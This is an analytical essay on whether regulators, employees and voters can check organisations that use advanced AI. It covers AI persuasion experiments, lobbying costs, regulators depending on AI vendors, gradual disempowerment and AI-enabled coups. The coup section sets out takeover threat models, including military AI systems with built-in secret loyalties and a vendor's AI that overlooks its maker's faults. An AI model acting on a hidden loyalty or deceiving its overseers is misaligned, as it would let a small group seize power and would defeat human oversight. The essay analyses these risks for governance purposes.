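The clean record can be grounds for confidence in internal ceilings or in outside checks, but not in both. If organisations nearly always have internal ceilings, the record is reassuring as long as AI organisations have them too. But it then provides almost no evidence that outsiders could stop an organisation without one, because they have hardly ever had to. If outsiders did the restraining, the record is good evidence that they can, but we would still need to explain why they so often acted late in the documented cases. One possible explanation is that those cases threatened the public and not the state.

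The calculation also treats all firms as equally hard to stop. If highly capable AI made an organisation harder to stop than any earlier firm, even the 0.03% in the bottom row would not apply to it.

### Limits that AI might loosen

Firms have an internal limit partly because people are expensive to train and slow to coordinate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. Copies could start work with the same knowledge and instructions, so the company would have much less to explain to them.

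But each copy would then learn different things from its own work, and the others would have to find out what it had learned. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises many predictions about AI for treating technology as if it developed by its own logic, but he accepts that future systems will almost certainly face physical constraints, energy constraints and limits on communication between AI agents.

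A physical bottleneck can limit how much AI speeds up a company, even if it takes up little of the time at present. Suppose a company needs ten years to develop a new battery, eight for analysis and two for building and testing prototypes. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the project takes about 2.08 years, which is 4.8 times faster overall. Even instant analysis would only make it five times faster. That could still be enough for the company to move faster than a regulator can respond, but the bottleneck would at least give outsiders something to control, such as the supply of chips or electricity.

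Employees can restrain a company too, by refusing orders, leaking documents or leaving. OpenAI's president dropped a planned political donation after many of the company's staff objected. An organisation that gives most of its work to AI systems has fewer people who could object to its decisions, and fewer who would know about them.

### AI persuasion against expert humans

Changing people's minds in conversation used to require skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do it better. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite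 debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points. The AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the same length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

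The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

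Most of these effects faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither AI nor human persuaders detectably affected a new donation decision after four and a half months.

This is strong evidence about survey participants who agreed to a conversation of about 14 minutes, but weaker evidence about regulation. None of the experiments tested regulators making official decisions, and a regulator can ask her staff to check a claim or call someone on the other side. The effect fades, but that matters less in politics because a legislator has to stay persuaded only until the vote. Wagner's theory of information capture also suggests that agencies would be vulnerable to AI's ability to produce many claims, since she described companies overwhelming officials with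 more than they could assess.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations might get the best systems first, or the companies that build them might decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. A developer fighting a safety rule could benefit in both ways. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. And a campaign still has to reach people and hold their attention, which may matter more than how persuasive it is.

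### Cheap experts for both sides

Much of a lobbyist's work is expert labour, such as drafting bills, finding cost figures and writing technical comments. Suppose manufacturers file 40 objections to a solvent limit, each costing $10,000 in experts' time, and AI cuts the cost of each to $100. The total falls from $400,000 to $4,000. A patients' group that previously could not afford to answer the objections can now do so, so AI narrows the gap between the two sides if a lack of experts had kept the group out.

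But the manufacturers could also spend the original $400,000 on 4,000 objections, and the agency would have to consider them all. It could use AI to sort them, though officials would still have to decide which ones were right. The patients would also have to answer many more objections, and the side with more money could keep filing them.

Cheap AI assistants would solve only part of the problem Olson identified. A buyer who loses $10 a year to a rule need not spend an evening learning about it if an assistant can explain it in a minute. But her complaint is still one among millions, and she can leave the complaining to others. Officials may also give less weight to letters that take no effort to write.

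### Regulators with AI, and where they get it

The most direct answer to the sixth premise is that regulators can use AI too. An agency could use it to read every record a lender keeps, instead of the few accounts an examiner thinks to request. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that only a small number of firms build the most advanced systems, so the law can keep track of them without a huge expansion of government. He also thinks AI will change government itself, and the kinds of oversight that are possible, in ways nobody can predict.

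However, an agency with few possible suppliers may have to buy its AI from a company it supervises. That company might sell it a system that overlooks the company's own faults. Even an honest supplier gains protection, because an agency that can't do its daily work without a company will hesitate to shut that company down. The Office of Thrift Supervision faced a milder version of this problem with Washington Mutual, whose fees paid for more than a tenth of the agency's budget.

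The dependence could spread well beyond one agency. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Officials would formally make every decision, but few could judge the advice without asking another AI system. A government could protect itself by buying from several developers, running the systems on its own computers, and using one company's AI to check another's. These precautions cost money and work less well if all the developers want the same thing.

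### A three-year freeze in doublings

Doug Fiefia, whose AI safety bill the White House opposed in Utah, criticised a proposal in Congress to override state AI rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel, as Keith reports. One way to put a number on this is to measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, three years contain nine doublings, and task length grows by a factor of

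2⁹ = 512

A system that could handle a one-hour task at the start of the freeze could then handle a 512-hour task by the end, about 13 weeks of full-time work. The table shows the results for slower progress.

| Task length doubles every | Doublings in three years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 6 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |

The factor of 512 follows from the assumed doubling rate and would be hard to confirm, because current tests can barely measure tasks that long. Task length is also not a measure of danger, and a company whose AI can work 512 times longer is not 512 times harder to restrain. But even at one doubling a year, legislators who had to wait three years would be writing rules for a very different technology.

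Past corrections took longer than the proposed freeze. At least four years passed between the first warning and the correction in the Washington Mutual case, and 19 in the offshore drilling case. At one doubling every four months, four years would bring 4,096-fold growth. Nineteen years would bring 57 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^17, and the size of that figure is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

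Some checks are fast. The US government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 without waiting for a new law, and a freeze on state rules would not have prevented that. Speed matters most for checks that work through general rules, which can take years to write and defend in court.

Ball sees another problem with such rules. He expects AI capabilities that are expensive now to cost about a tenth as much within a year, so a model-based threshold that covers only the leading developers today would soon cover small firms that can't afford to comply. He would regulate companies instead of models and leave the oversight to government-approved private bodies, as California's SB 813 would. Developers that opted in to this oversight would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their systems.

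Ball's plan would strengthen one external check by weakening another, the courts. The private bodies would need the safeguards he includes against competing by lowering standards, because banks' freedom to choose their supervisor has created the same danger. The plan is worthwhile only if these bodies prevent more harm than the lawsuits would have.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Outside checks can weaken even if nobody is trying to escape control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over companies and governments simply because these institutions stop needing them. Governments now depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. People can therefore influence institutions by threatening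 to withhold taxes, labour or spending, as well as by voting.

States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens. They need less from them in taxes and can buy the loyalty of important groups, so they have less reason to give ordinary people a say. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits supplied most public revenue, other governments would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring or restricting them.

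Competition would push institutions to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that let AI decide faster, and countries would face similar pressure from military rivals. Companies could then spend their growing wealth on lobbying and publicity, as the tobacco industry did, to make further automation easier.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that checks between institutions might not help, because strengthening one can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This protects people against lost wages, but they come to rely on the government for income while it no longer depends on them.

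The six premises assume that AI loosens limits inside an organisation while external checks stay as strong as before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI also weakens external checks, including strikes, consumer pressure and eventually elections. If they are right, the premises understate the problem.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People form opinions about a technology and organise for or against it, and this can slow or reverse the trend. Their expectations can have effects before the technology arrives, as when depositors who believe that a bank will fail make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. American voters had already begun to react by late 2026, when 43 cities approved restrictions on data centres.

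His objection is fair for the scenario as a whole, which includes little serious conflict. But he overstates it, because Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that mutually reinforcing pressures would make this hard. Resistance also needs leverage. Workers can threaten to strike today because their employers need them, but a movement that forms after AI has replaced them can't make that threat. Opposition therefore has a better chance early, even if the danger is harder to demonstrate then.

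*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, gives reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and machines. Income from AI would go to those owners, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50%. The reply's author therefore expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its makers intend are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though AI does what its makers intend.

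The same reply argues that governments can regulate companies, that only a few companies and states lead in AI, and that truthful AI could help their leaders to coordinate. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. But the sixth premise casts doubt on whether governments can regulate these companies. And a small number of executives and officials who coordinate easily may, like Olson's small groups, protect their own position without protecting anyone else's.

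*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, relies on political remedies. It argues that people will keep the power to vote and legislate, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or let AI-run corporations grow only as they earn a record of trustworthiness. People could also require developers to vary how they train their systems, so that the systems don't all end up with the same goals. These powers are real, but they depend on officials willing to enforce the resulting rules, as the payday lending rule showed.

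### Coups that need fewer people

Other researchers worry about people deliberately using AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for this concern in the report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, defended the argument in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Davidson starts from the history of coups without AI. Mature democracies have rarely suffered military coups, but they have been less secure against executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one by one. He cites Venezuela, which went from a long-standing democracy to an authoritarian state, and Hungary, where he sees the same process under way. Executive coups matter for the argument about firms because a leader who fills courts and legislatures with loyalists also disables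 the outside checks on his allies in business.

AI could make an executive coup easier in two ways. A leader with better AI than his opponents could outmanoeuvre them in the long struggle over courts, elections and public support. He would also need fewer people to cooperate. Today he has to persuade officials and soldiers, many of whom would refuse to break the law. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because too much of society refused to cooperate. With enough capable AI, a government could replace the people who refused.

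Davidson's most extreme example is the armed forces. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. He says current law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president's orders, which would remove the obstacle this loyalty poses.

Filan asked why a coup backed by only a minority of the military can succeed. Davidson drew on *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce victory, hoping nobody will contradict them. Even soldiers who dislike the new leader may obey if they think everyone else has accepted him.

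Filan also suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems' loyalties varied as much as people's do. Davidson replied that plotters might need only 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. The reply is convincing only if those 90% would stay passive, and a military could instead design them to defend the lawful government. A company that trains military AI would be well placed to build in a secret loyalty, so the military would also need a way to detect one.

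A leader's other advantage, having better AI than his opponents, would soon disappear if competing developers released similar systems within months, unless he could stop his opponents from using them. A president could do that by placing loyal officials inside the leading AI companies, and he might sincerely call this a safeguard against a coup by the companies' owners.
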